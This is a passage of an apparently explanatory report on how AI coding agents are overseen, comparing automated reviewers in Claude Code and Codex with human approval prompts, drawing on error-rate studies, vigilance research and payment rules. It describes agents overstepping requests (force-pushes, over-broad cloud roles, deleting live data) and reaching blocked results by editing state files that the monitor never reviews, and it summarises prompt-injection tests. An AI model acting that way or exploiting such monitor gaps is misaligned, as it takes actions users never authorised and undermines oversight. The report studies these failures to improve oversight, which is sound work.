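Real attempts probably aren't independent, since a reviewer that recognises one version of an action will often recognise the next. Even so, the number of blocks, not the danger of any one action, determines whether the user hears about a problem.

The shop's job would probably go through auto mode like this:

| Action | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| Read the discount rules | Runs without review |
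| Edit the checkout code | Runs without review |
| Run the tests | Runs without review if the owner has pre-approved the test command; otherwise goes to the reviewer |
| Rewrite past orders in the live database | Goes to the reviewer, which blocks production changes unless the owner asked for this one specifically |
| Deploy the new version | Goes to the reviewer, which may allow it because the owner asked for the page to go live |
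| Pay the supplier | Goes to the reviewer, which may allow it because the owner asked for it |

Auto mode mainly checks whether an action goes beyond what the user wanted. The owner wanted all six high-risk actions, so they might not see any of them. Even if the agent has misread the discount rule, the deployment is still authorised. To review the deployment first, the owner has to add a rule that forces a prompt.

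The test that empties the live database could also get through. If the owner has pre-approved the test command, the reviewer never receives it. Otherwise, the reviewer receives what looks like an ordinary test and may have no information showing that a configuration file contains the live database's password.

### What the reviewer may see

The reviewer gets the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the actions the agent has taken, except simple reads and searches. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the reviewer with a claim such as "this is safe because the user implicitly approved it earlier".

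Anthropic also withholds the results of the agent's actions, such as the contents of a web page, from the reviewer, because an attacker could have planted instructions in them. If a web page tells the agent to send passwords to an outside address, the reviewer doesn't see the page, but it can still judge the agent's attempt to send the passwords, which the user didn't request. A separate program scans incoming material for planted instructions and warns the agent about them.

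With this protection, the reviewer lacks some relevant facts. If the agent tries to cancel a computing job called "abc123" that the user never mentioned, the reviewer can't determine whether the agent looked up the name or made it up. Anthropic accepted that limitation in March but has since supplied some of the missing facts by other means. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code now checks whether there is any and passes the answer to the reviewer.

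The reviewer also blocks a forced deletion if the target comes from a variable whose value the reviewer can't find. The agent can try again with the folder's exact name written out, so that the reviewer can check what would be deleted.

When one agent hands work to another, the second agent receives the first agent's instruction in place of a user's message, so almost any action the first agent requests looks authorised. The reviewer therefore checks the instruction before the second agent starts, each action as it works, and the whole history at the end.

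### What it blocks

In March the default policy had more than 20 rules, which Anthropic sorted into four groups.

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Destroying data or sending it out | Overwriting a repository's history, deleting cloud storage in bulk, sending internal data outside |
| Weakening security | Turning off logs, leaving a way to get back into a machine, changing the agent's own permissions |
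| Using things the agent has no reason to trust | Running code copied from outside, searching for usable passwords, sending data to a service the user never named |
| Avoiding review or affecting other people | Deploying to a live system, changing shared resources, stopping jobs the agent didn't start |

The last group resembles the earlier criterion of harm to people outside the task. The list also covers steps that prepare for harm, such as the search for a token before the PocketOS deletion.

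Anthropic has since added many rules and relaxed some. In March, the reviewer blocked pushes to a project's main branch, the version that everyone shares. It now allows these pushes by default but checks their contents, and it still separately checks pushes to branches whose names suggest a live release.

Users can edit the policy, but Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* warns that a custom list replaces the built-in one unless it includes a marker that keeps the defaults. A user who adds a single rule and forgets the marker could remove the built-in rules against production deployments. The reviewer ignores policy lists in the project's own settings files, since anyone who contributed to the code could otherwise write their own exemptions. But it reads the project's standing instructions, so those can still influence its decisions.

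### How many false alarms, and how many misses?

Anthropic published error rates for the reviewer in March 2026. The company measured false alarms on 10,000 real actions by its own employees and misses on two smaller sets of dangerous actions.

| Measure | Stage one alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm rate | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| False alarms per 10,000 harmless actions | 850 | 40 |
| Miss rate on 52 real overeager actions | 6.6% | 17% |
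| Miss rate on 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Stage two removes 810 of the 850 false alarms. About 80 actions in the shop's job could reach the reviewer, so the agent would run into a false alarm roughly once every three jobs. It would usually only have to try something else.

Stage two is needed because most of the actions stage one flags are harmless. Suppose there are ten dangerous actions for every 10,000 harmless ones. Stage one would flag about nine of the ten, along with 850 harmless actions, so only about one flag in 92 would be correct. A person who had to answer those flags would soon develop approval fatigue. After both stages, about one block in six would be correct.

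Stage two also raises the miss rate. By these figures, stage one had flagged about six in ten of the dangerous actions that got through, and stage two then cleared them. More reasoning helped the reviewer recognise harmless actions, but it also gave it more chances to justify harmful ones.

The 17% is also uncertain because it represents about nine misses out of 52 cases, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee refused an action or somebody flagged it later. They exclude dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which the reviewer might also be more likely to miss.

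### Most misses were about consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger, such as a deletion or overwritten history, but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

In one of Anthropic's examples, a user tells an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the agent tries a force-push, which replaces the shared history with the agent's version. The request is related to the action, but the user didn't mention overwriting anything. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the reviewer treated that one approval as standing permission.

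Danger is often easier to judge than consent because it depends on what the command does. Consent depends on what a person meant by a few words, often written before anyone knew what the job would involve. The shop owner's request to "correct the affected orders" clearly covers the 40 orders with a double discount. It's less clear whether the request covers recalculating every order from the past year, which an agent might consider the most reliable method.

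Anthropic now lets a user's request override a block only if the message directly and specifically describes the exact action. For example, "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise a force-push, but "force-push this branch" does. This standard is easy to state but harder for the reviewer to apply to ordinary language. In March, Anthropic reported that it had tried to fix the problem by rewording the reviewer's instructions, but had found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

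A human approver could make the same mistake. If the prompt is only "update orders", the owner will probably approve it, because that was the request. With the prompt "change 9,200 orders, of which 40 had a double discount", the owner can see where the action goes beyond the request.

### When the request is vague

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 requests for work on software systems. Each request made the user's aim clear but deliberately left the target, the possible extent of the damage or the level of risk unclear. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and the researchers compared auto mode's decision on each with the correct answer.

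In Ji and colleagues' test, which used deliberately ambiguous tasks, auto mode missed 81% of the actions it should have blocked. Anthropic's 17% miss rate came from everyday work, so the two results are consistent, and the difference shows how much a miss rate depends on the clarity of the request. False alarms also rose, to 32% of the harmless actions that reached the reviewer.

Part of the problem was that many actions never reached the reviewer. Of the 253 actions, 37% were edits inside the project folder, which auto mode allows without review. When the agent couldn't use the normal command for a job, it often got the same result by editing a file that recorded the system's state. This happened most on clean-up tasks, where auto mode missed 93% of the actions it should have blocked.

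The exemption for project files is based on type and location, and it relies on people being able to inspect and reverse edits later. They usually can with program code, but they may not be able to if another system reads the file and acts on it within seconds. Codex makes a related distinction at startup, when it recommends letting the agent edit freely in folders under version control and giving it read-only access in other folders.

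The miss rate was 70% even for the 160 actions that reached the reviewer, so sending the reviewer the remaining actions would not have been enough. Ji and colleagues published their results in April 2026, and Anthropic has revised the policy many times since.

### Better facts and firmer limits

One later revision came from a test by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company. Over two weeks, Apollo inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and showed Anthropic some of the attacks the reviewer missed. According to Anthropic, the main fix was to give the reviewer more information about its surroundings, such as whether a repository was public and whether it contained unsaved work.

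Apollo then ran a second test that included attacks Anthropic had never seen. On those, the improved reviewer caught about half of the attacks the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. These figures aren't comparable with the earlier 17%, because Apollo's attacks were deliberately malicious, while the 52 earlier cases came from agents trying to help. The fix suggests that some misses happen because the reviewer lacks a fact about the target.

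Context can help a reviewer catch actions that look routine on their own. In one case inside Anthropic, somebody asked Claude for read-only access to billing records, and Claude tried to assign a role with full control of the whole cloud account. Granting access is a normal administrative action, but the reviewer blocked this one because the role went far beyond the request.

Anthropic also made some blocks impossible to override in auto mode. Sending code or secrets to an outside destination now counts as a "hard denial", which the reviewer should never approve, even when the user asks for it. A user who still wants to do it must leave auto mode or run the command themselves. A specific request or a listed exception can override most other blocks.

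Hard denials avoid the problem of consent because they apply whether or not the user has consented. They suit actions that are rarely necessary and very harmful when wrong. The shop couldn't use one for deployments, because it has to deploy to stay in business. The reviewer must still recognise that an action belongs to the forbidden category, so a hard denial is less certain than a fixed rule that blocks an exact command.

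### How OpenAI's agents ask

Codex first selects actions to check by whether they reach outside the agent's sandbox. The agent works freely inside the sandbox but needs approval for actions such as making blocked network connections, editing files outside the permitted folders and visiting new websites. Either the user or an automated reviewer can approve these actions. OpenAI's *Auto-review* shows that this reviewer differs from Anthropic's in several ways.

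| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Actions the reviewer checks | Nearly everything except reads, searches, project edits and actions that a fixed rule has settled | Requests to go beyond the sandbox or use certain outside tools |
| Results of earlier actions | Mostly withheld | Included when relevant |
| The agent's messages to the user | Withheld | Included |
| Looking up more facts | Claude Code supplies a few, such as unsaved work | The reviewer can make its own read-only checks, but rarely does |
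| Repeated refusals | Three in a row or 20 in a session bring back permission prompts | Three in a row or ten of the last 50 reviews stop the agent's current turn |

OpenAI's reviewer can have more information about the target, but it also reads material that an attacker may have written, which might make it easier to mislead. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers found ways to get approval for commands that should have gone to the user, and that OpenAI was working on fixes.

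Trajectory Labs, hired by Anthropic, ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each against both products. None of the attacks succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.8% succeeded with Auto-review and 19% with no restrictions. Auto-review therefore stopped about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked.

The test can't show which reviewer has the better design. Without any reviewer, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the Claude models, so auto mode had almost nothing to stop. Trajectory Labs had also tuned the attacks against an older Claude model, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review soon afterwards.

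Codex lets a user overrule a refusal, but the approval covers only the exact action the reviewer refused and allows only one more attempt. The reviewer checks that attempt too, and can refuse again if the policy doesn't let users override that type of refusal. These limits keep one approval from turning into general permission, which was a common cause of misses in Claude Code.

Agents that use a web browser pose a different problem, because almost every action is a click or typing. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* describes an early browsing agent that refused some high-risk tasks and asked for confirmation before critical actions. Its successor, ChatGPT agent, kept this approach and also has a "watch mode", in which the user must supervise the agent on certain sites.

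When ChatGPT agent launched in 2025, it needed somebody to keep watching while it sent an email, and it refused to make bank transfers, according to ITPro's *Everything you need to know about OpenAI’s new agent for ChatGPT*. A consequential click needed a single confirmation. These different amounts of oversight are closer to the flight-path guide's levels of vulnerability than to a single list of steps to approve.

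### Limits on payments

Payments are easier to check than shell commands because each one has an amount and a recipient. The shop owner could give the agent a card with a limit of $100 per payment. That wouldn't stop the agent from making 20 payments of $90, so the card also needs a limit on the total. Surapani and colleagues consider limits on accumulated effects one of the main unsolved problems in authorising agents, though for money the total is simple to calculate.

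A signed mandate is more specific. It records what the user has authorised, for example one payment of up to $800 to a named supplier before Friday. The digital signature lets the supplier or the bank confirm that nobody has altered the record. The bank can then reject any payment that doesn't match it, so the agent never has to judge what it is allowed to do.

Banks in the European Union already decide which payments need a closer check. Under rules published in 2018, a customer normally has to confirm an online payment with two independent proofs of identity, such as a password and a code from a phone. The confirmation is valid only for that amount and recipient.

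A bank may skip this challenge for payments of up to €30. But it must keep a running tally and challenge the customer again once the unchecked payments total more than €100 or number more than five, depending on which limit the bank uses. An agent's permission system could treat small deletions or edits the same way, allowing each one without a check until together they exceed a set limit.

For larger amounts, the exemption depends on the payment provider's fraud record. The provider may skip the challenge for low-risk card payments of up to €100 if its fraud rate is no higher than 0.13%, and for payments of up to €500 if the rate is no higher than 0.01%. It loses the exemption if its fraud rate rises above the limit. An AI developer could similarly let its agents take more actions without checks if those actions rarely cause harm, but it would first need to know how often unchecked actions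 do cause harm.

Neither a mandate nor a bank's challenge can show that an invoice is genuine. If a forger changes the account details on the invoice and the owner copies them into the mandate, the payment will still match the mandate.

### What governments ask for

Official guidance on agents uses similar grounds for choosing which steps to check. In its governance framework for agents, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority lists four reasons to require human approval: high stakes, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and limits set by the user. A list drawn up in advance can cover three of these reasonably well, but a person or system has to follow the rest of the task to notice unusual behaviour.

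Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk AI system, which includes overriding its output and stopping it. It mostly leaves open which actions need approval beforehand. One exception is identifying people from a distance by their faces or other physical traits, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

In the Act, "high-risk" describes the purpose of a whole system rather than a particular step. *AI Agents Under EU Law* explains that an agent that ranks job applicants is high-risk because it affects people's access to work. A coding agent generally isn't, even if one of its commands could destroy a company's records, so Article 14 probably wouldn't apply to the shop's agent.

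The Act doesn't define "agent" either, and by early 2026 the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents. *AI Agents Under EU Law* advises developers to start with a complete inventory of the agent's outside actions, the data it handles, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. A careful inventory for the shop would include the live database's password on the test machine, which neither the list of six actions nor auto mode's reviewer would reveal.

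## Do people catch more by watching throughout or by approving single steps?

Putting an approval step in the right place doesn't help if the person approves the dangerous action anyway. In one test, 1,053 people approved 86% of the plainly dangerous commands that appeared among their permission prompts. People who watch a whole task also miss a lot, because their attention fades and dangerous events are rare. Approving single steps has one clear advantage, which is that the agent waits and the action stays on the screen until the person decides. This evidence comes from separate studies of watching and approving, so it doesn't directly show which catches more.

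### Watching a screen where little happens

During the Second World War, British radar observers on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay watched their screens for the blips of German submarines. They were well trained and had every reason to concentrate, but they missed more blips the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. He had people watch a pointer step around a clock-like dial and report each double step.

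According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter published by the US National Academies, accuracy in Mackworth's test fell by about 10 percent in the first half hour and then more slowly over the rest of the two-hour session. Many later experiments found the same decline, and at least half of the final loss occurred in the first 15 minutes.

*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews what reduces this decline. Mackworth found that a phone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove it, but urging people to pay attention had no effect. In a later experiment, a 30-second break every five minutes greatly reduced the decline. The shop owner could take such breaks without missing anything, since the agent can pause too. Feedback would be harder to arrange, because someone or something else must first find the errors the owner missed.

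People also detect fewer of the important signals when the unimportant ones come faster, even if the important ones make up the same share of the total. An agent that runs a harmless command every few seconds should therefore be harder to monitor than a slower one.

An agent's log is quite different from a clock dial, though. In some experiments with six to 36 sources of signals, the decline was small or absent over several hours, although people still missed signals throughout. Reading code might hold a person's attention better than watching a pointer, or it might tire them sooner. The laboratory work is a good reason to expect that owners will miss some of an agent's errors, but we can't use it to estimate what fraction.

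Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, concluded from the early research that even a highly motivated person can't watch for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An automatic alarm has to do that job, but then somebody must notice if the alarm fails, and operators stop checking a system that has worked well for a long time. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, since people "can write down numbers without noticing what they are".

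Bainbridge also observed that companies automate a decision because a computer makes it faster or better than a person, and then ask a person to check that the computer is right. The person can't follow every decision as it happens and can judge only whether the results look acceptable. The owner watching 120 code edits is in much the same position.

Watching can still help. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tested people on web pages designed to manipulate them, for example with hidden terms. In 14 of 16 tasks, people were less likely to fall for the manipulation when they supervised an agent. But they focused on the path the agent had chosen and noticed less of the rest of the page.

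### Why people miss rare dangers

People are more likely to miss a target when it is rare, even if they don't have to watch for long. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment in which the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search images for a target. People missed the target 7% of the time when it appeared in half the images, and 30% of the time when it appeared in 1% of them. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) cites miss rates that rise from 10% to 30% or 40% across many tasks as targets become rarer. Radiologists and airport baggage screeners show a similar pattern.

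The main cause seems to be that people demand more evidence before they report a target. Psychologists separate this threshold from sensitivity, which is how well a person can tell targets from everything else. Suppose we score how suspicious each image feels to the person viewing it. Harmless images average 0 and dangerous ones 2.5, both with a standard deviation of 1.

| The person reports danger above | Dangerous images missed | Harmless images flagged |
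|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 11% | 11% |
| 2.0 | 31% | 2% |

The person can tell danger from safety equally well in both rows. Moving the threshold from 1.25 to 2.0 nearly triples the misses but prevents most of the false alarms, so it feels sensible to someone who rarely sees a real danger.

Researchers still disagree about whether the same shift explains the vigilance decrement. Klein and Feltmate describe some studies that found a higher threshold and others that found lower sensitivity, as well as the possibility that people stop looking for a while. The cause matters for prompt design because clearer information can help someone who can't tell a safe command from a dangerous one, but not someone who isn't reading.

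Searching an image is more like approving a single step than watching throughout. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the signals in vigilance experiments are brief, whereas a screening image remains until the expert moves on. An approval gate likewise holds the step until the owner decides, so the owner can't miss it by looking away at the wrong second. But the images in Wolfe's experiments also stayed in view, and the searchers still missed 30% of the rare targets.

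Concentrating oversight helps with rarity only if dangerous actions make up a larger share of what a person sees. Suppose one shop job in ten contains a single dangerous action, always at one of the six marked steps. An owner who approves all 200 actions in each job would see a dangerous one about once in 2,000 prompts. An owner who approves only the six marked steps would see one about once in 60, or 1.7% of the time. That is a big improvement, but still close to the 1% rate at which Wolfe's searchers did so badly.

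### Reviewing what an agent has done

Recent experiments with agents show that people can check the work for several minutes and still miss the fault. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people with at least basic Python skills each completed six programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect but passed the tests provided. Participants knew that passing the tests did not guarantee correct code. The shop owner would face the same situation at the deployment gate if the agent had misread the discount rule.

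Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 such tasks, or 39%. In 79% of the tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects and advanced programmers 57%, but these groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference.

Visible failures seem to make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came straight after a task with an obvious failure, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These groups are small, and over the whole experiment people did no better after an obvious failure than before one.

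*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studied the harder problem of an agent that misleads its user because an attacker has compromised it. The 303 participants did ordinary tasks, such as choosing the best candidate from a set of CVs. With only a general warning at the start, 8.6% noticed anything odd. With a reminder beside every reply, 20% did. With an alert that interrupted the work when the agent's output was suspicious, 25% did.

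The alert worked best where people could check quickly. For an agent that searched the web, it raised the share of people who noticed the attack from about 10% to 50%. For one that compared travel options, where checking meant reading through an itinerary's details, the share rose only from 8% to 15%. Some people who missed the attack also trusted the agent more because they took the alerts as a sign that the system was protecting them.

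### One dangerous command among the prompts

Anthropic tested permission prompts more directly in the study behind its August 2026 decision to make auto mode the default. A research company recruited 1,053 paid testers to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Once in each session, the company replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it.

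The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while auto mode's reviewer blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that the reviewer blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and that the testers refused six that the reviewer allowed. The other figures in the table are calculated from these by subtraction.

| | Person refused | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
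| Reviewer allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If either the person or the reviewer could stop a command, they would stop 943 of the 1,053. Adding the person raises detection from the reviewer's 89.0% to 89.6%.

The gain is smaller than the 13.6% figure suggests, because a second check adds most when it catches what the first one misses. People stopped 15% of the commands that the reviewer blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed, so they also missed most of the commands that the reviewer missed.

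The order of the checks matters even more. Suppose the reviewer flags commands for the user to decide on instead of blocking them. If users treated these requests like any other prompt, they would approve 800 of the 937 commands the reviewer caught, and detection would fall to 13%. Users should catch more if the request explains the danger, but a company that lets them overrule its reviewer with one click could lose much of the benefit.

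### What fewer prompts could achieve

The testers' detection rate also fell as sessions went on, while the reviewer's stayed the same. Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

These figures give a rough idea of how much concentrating human attention could help. An owner who approves every action in the shop's job reaches the first database change after 194 prompts, so they would catch dangerous actions at the late rate of 5%. If asking about only six actions restored the early rate of 17%, the owner would catch more than three times as many, though 83% would still get through.

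The arithmetic from the start of the report supports the same conclusion. Concentrating oversight beats approving everything if *d* / *d*₀ is greater than 1 / *h*, where *h* is the share of harm at the marked steps. Here *d* / *d*₀ is 17 ÷ 5 = 3.4, so the marked steps need to account for only a little more than 29% of the harm. The threshold is this low because approving everything catches so little. With *h* at 0.86, from the invented costs used earlier, the owner's six approvals would prevent 0.86 × 0.17, or about 15% of all harm. A reviewer that stopped 89% of the harm at the same steps would prevent about 77% of all harm.

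Even the threefold gain is uncertain, because Anthropic doesn't report how the research company chose when to insert the command. Testers who click through quickly may also get through more prompts. The late group would then contain a larger share of careless testers, and the same person's attention would fall by less than the figures suggest.

The study was large enough that chance alone would move the 13.6% by only about two percentage points. Its lack of realism is a bigger problem, because the testers were not working on their own code and would have lost nothing if it had been destroyed. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* found that motivation can reduce this kind of miss, so people protecting their own work would probably do better. It is unclear how much better, since the wartime radar observers had plenty of motivation and still missed signals.

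Anthropic also sells the product that did better. It paid for the study, chose the comparison and published the result in an announcement for auto mode. It didn't report there how many harmless commands the reviewer blocked in the same test, which matters because a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic's earlier false alarm rate of 0.4% makes it unlikely that the reviewer scored well by blocking too much.

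The dangerous commands were also obvious, unlike the ambiguous cases on which Ji and colleagues found a miss rate of 81%. The gap between people and the reviewer could be much smaller on ambiguous cases.

### A test with fewer prompts

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether people decide better when they see fewer prompts. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the day's goals. The other seven, such as reading private messages or permanently deleting an old timesheet, went beyond those goals.

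One group approved every action. For another, a model decided which actions to ask about. The last group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something, and reading private information.

| Who decided when to ask | Prompts per person | Overreach blocked | Overreach approved when prompted |
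|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody; every action had a prompt | 18.0 | 60% | 40% |
| A model | 10.0 | 54% | 46% |
| The user's own rules | 10.9 | 40% | 67% |

Neither way of reducing prompts improved protection, and protection got worse when users set their own rules. After adjustment, the group that set rules blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than the group asked to approve every step. People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions, and then approved two-thirds of the overreach they saw.

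The group whose model chose the prompts is closer to the design with six gates. All seven unwanted actions were among its ten prompts, so rarity wasn't the problem. Participants spent about 12 seconds on each prompt, compared with eight seconds in the group that approved everything, but they blocked no more of the unwanted actions. They may have taken longer only because the remaining prompts were harder to judge.

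Some of these approvals were probably not ordinary mistakes. Nearly everyone let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, a call nobody had asked for but many people might welcome. Excluding that action changes the results little. The rules may have made people more permissive because they felt that writing them had already protected them, but Yan compared whole designs and can't isolate the cause. Yan also added extra people to the rules group after the random assignment, which somewhat weakens the comparison.

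In these sessions, cutting the number of prompts from 18 to about ten didn't make people choose more carefully. The sessions lasted about 11 minutes, including the questionnaires, so they don't show what happens after hundreds of prompts.

### What happened in real sessions

Anthropic also compared the two approaches in everyday use. From May to June 2026, it took Claude Code sessions from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data, choosing sessions that its safety system had flagged for review. A model scored each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a live database.

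Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Manual approval had the higher rate at every level of severity that Anthropic tested.

This comparison involves real users with something to lose, which the experiment lacked. But it covers only flagged sessions, and the share that the system flags may differ between the two modes. Suppose each mode has 10,000 sessions, six of which contain serious harm. If the system flags 100 manual sessions and 250 auto mode sessions, perhaps because blocked attempts look suspicious, and catches all six harmful sessions in each mode, the rates of serious harm among flagged sessions would be 6% and 2.4%. Auto mode would look more than twice as safe even though the two modes were equally safe.

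Anthropic hasn't published the number of sessions behind either rate. Users also chose their own mode, so those who kept manual approval may have been doing more delicate work. The result is consistent with the experiment, but we can't use it to estimate how much harm auto mode prevents.

### Why people reject plans but not actions

Users of Claude Code reject only 3% of requests to approve a single action, but they reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work. So people who routinely approve single actions do object when they are asked about a plan instead.

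A plan is probably easier to judge than a single command. It is in ordinary language, it comes while the user is still thinking about the task, and the user knows better than anyone what the result should be. Users also object to plans often, and someone who wants to change two in five has a reason to read the next one. After approving 100 harmless commands, by contrast, a user expects the next to be harmless too.

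The 39% isn't a detection rate, because many of the rejected plans were probably safe but not what the user wanted, and it doesn't show how many dangerous plans people accepted. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which involving users in planning did not lead them to trust an agent the right amount. A plan also can't include an action that the agent only comes up with later, such as the volume deletion at PocketOS.

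A plan that stated the discount rule as the agent understood it could still let the shop's owner correct a misreading before the agent wrote any code. With only action prompts, the owner would have to find the misreading at the deployment gate.

### What a better prompt can do

Many approval prompts give people little information to judge by. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the user approved a prompt that showed the command but not its effect on the files (some reports fall into both groups). For example, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows every command in the script.

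A preview instead shows what the action would do. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. The study suggests that prompts should show whether the user could recover from the action. For the shop's database change, the preview could give the number of orders affected and the date of the last backup. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) notes that judging an action may require information that the action doesn't contain. For example, an $800 payment to a named account looks fine until the owner learns that last month's invoice had a different account number.

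Better presentation has had mixed results, however. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies at Microsoft, each with 12 people, on how users check a web-browsing agent's work. In the first, participants used the existing record of the agent's steps, and ten of 12 attempts to compare aquarium ticket prices ended with a wrong answer. In another task, one participant relied on an incorrect log and believed that a shopping cart held three items when it held only two.

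The researchers then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but they were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. With only 12 people, the study could have missed a modest gain in accuracy. Participants who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable. A tidy preview could mislead people in the same way if it gives the agent's reasons for an action instead of showing what the action will change.

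Yan's prompts already described each action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount, and people still approved at least 40% of the overreaching actions. Li and colleagues' result suggests that a preview is most likely to help when a person can check the important fact at a glance. For example, an owner who expects about 40 orders to change can quickly check a preview that says "Change 9,200 orders", but not a page of altered code.

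Forcing people to wait seems less promising. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* summarises seven methods Wolfe and colleagues tried for reducing missed targets, and slowing people down was among those that failed, but Caruso and colleagues cite a study in which a forced delay helped. A delay might stop someone from clicking out of habit, which causes some misses, but it can't make them examine the command.

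In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, people spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. People who found a defect also needed time to repair it, so the difference doesn't show that spending more time leads to better checking.

A second approver sounds like an obvious improvement. If two people each stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands and their mistakes were unrelated, together they would stop

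1 − (1 − 0.136)² ≈ 25%.

It would take about 15 such people to match the reviewer. Real approvers would probably add less, since they tend to miss the same things. Having two people search together also didn't help in Wolfe's experiments. Two people who check separately, or who know different things, might do better. For example, the shop owner knows which orders had a double discount, and a database specialist would know what the command does.

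Wolfe and colleagues had success only when they gave people short periods in which targets were common, with feedback on their answers. People then found more of the rare targets but also raised more false alarms. A company could similarly insert an occasional fake dangerous prompt and tell users when they approved it. Anthropic's study inserted such prompts but gave no feedback. Bainbridge warned against making a system seem to fail more often than it does, because operators would stop trusting it. Telling users to expect fake prompts would avoid some of that problem. They would also give users more prompts to answer, so they make more sense with six gates than with 200.

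### When a person is still worth asking

The day after Anthropic's announcement, the programmer Simon Willison accepted that asking people to approve every few steps doesn't produce safe behaviour. But he noted that auto mode still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wanted independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection. He also doubted that any version of auto mode could stop an attack in which a software package's instructions tell the agent to download some files with a helper program before running the tests, and the helper then steals the user's data.

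A human approver would probably miss it too, because the command looks like ordinary preparation for a test. Willison prefers to keep the agent away from data and tools that could do harm, which doesn't depend on a person or a model spotting the attack.

Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems, although testers in a study added just 0.6 percentage points to the reviewer's detection rate. The earlier shop example helps show when this advice makes sense. Each database change there carries an expected loss of $100, and the owner's review costs $5. If the reviewer stops 89% of that loss, $11 remains, so the owner's review is worth its cost only if it catches at least 45% of what the reviewer missed. The testers caught 5%, which would save the shop 57 cents per change.

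But auto mode's reviewer mainly judges whether an action goes beyond the user's request. It doesn't check for a wrong total in an update the owner requested, so nearly all the loss from such errors remains. The owner then needs to catch only one error in 20 for reviewing to be worthwhile. Even the beginners in Dissanayake and colleagues' study fixed about one hidden defect in six.

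## What does a list of risky steps miss?

An owner who judged every gated step perfectly would still miss some harm, because gates stop only the steps that somebody thought to list. A list can miss harm in five main ways. People may underrate a known danger, or an unlisted step may cause the same damage as a listed one. An earlier mistake can make a listed step look normal. Small steps can add up to a large loss, and an outsider can plant instructions in something the agent reads. Public accounts of agent incidents rarely explain why a check was missing, but investigations at refineries and software companies do.

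### Known equipment, wrong rating

On April 2, 2010, a heat exchanger burst at the Tesoro refinery in Anacortes, Washington, and seven workers died. Hot hydrogen had slowly cracked its steel, a kind of damage that refiners had known about since at least the 1940s. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Tesoro Anacortes Refinery Investigation Report* (2014) found that nobody had ever inspected the exchanger for this damage.

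Experts had concluded that the exchanger wasn't at risk. The industry uses a curve showing which combinations of temperature and hydrogen pressure are supposed to be safe for each type of steel. The experts compared the exchanger's design conditions with this curve because the refinery had no instruments to measure the real temperature at the exchanger's inlet. Deposits inside the equipment made the real temperature higher than the design temperature. API 581's formula also gives the exchanger a "Low Susceptibility" rating when the design figures are used.

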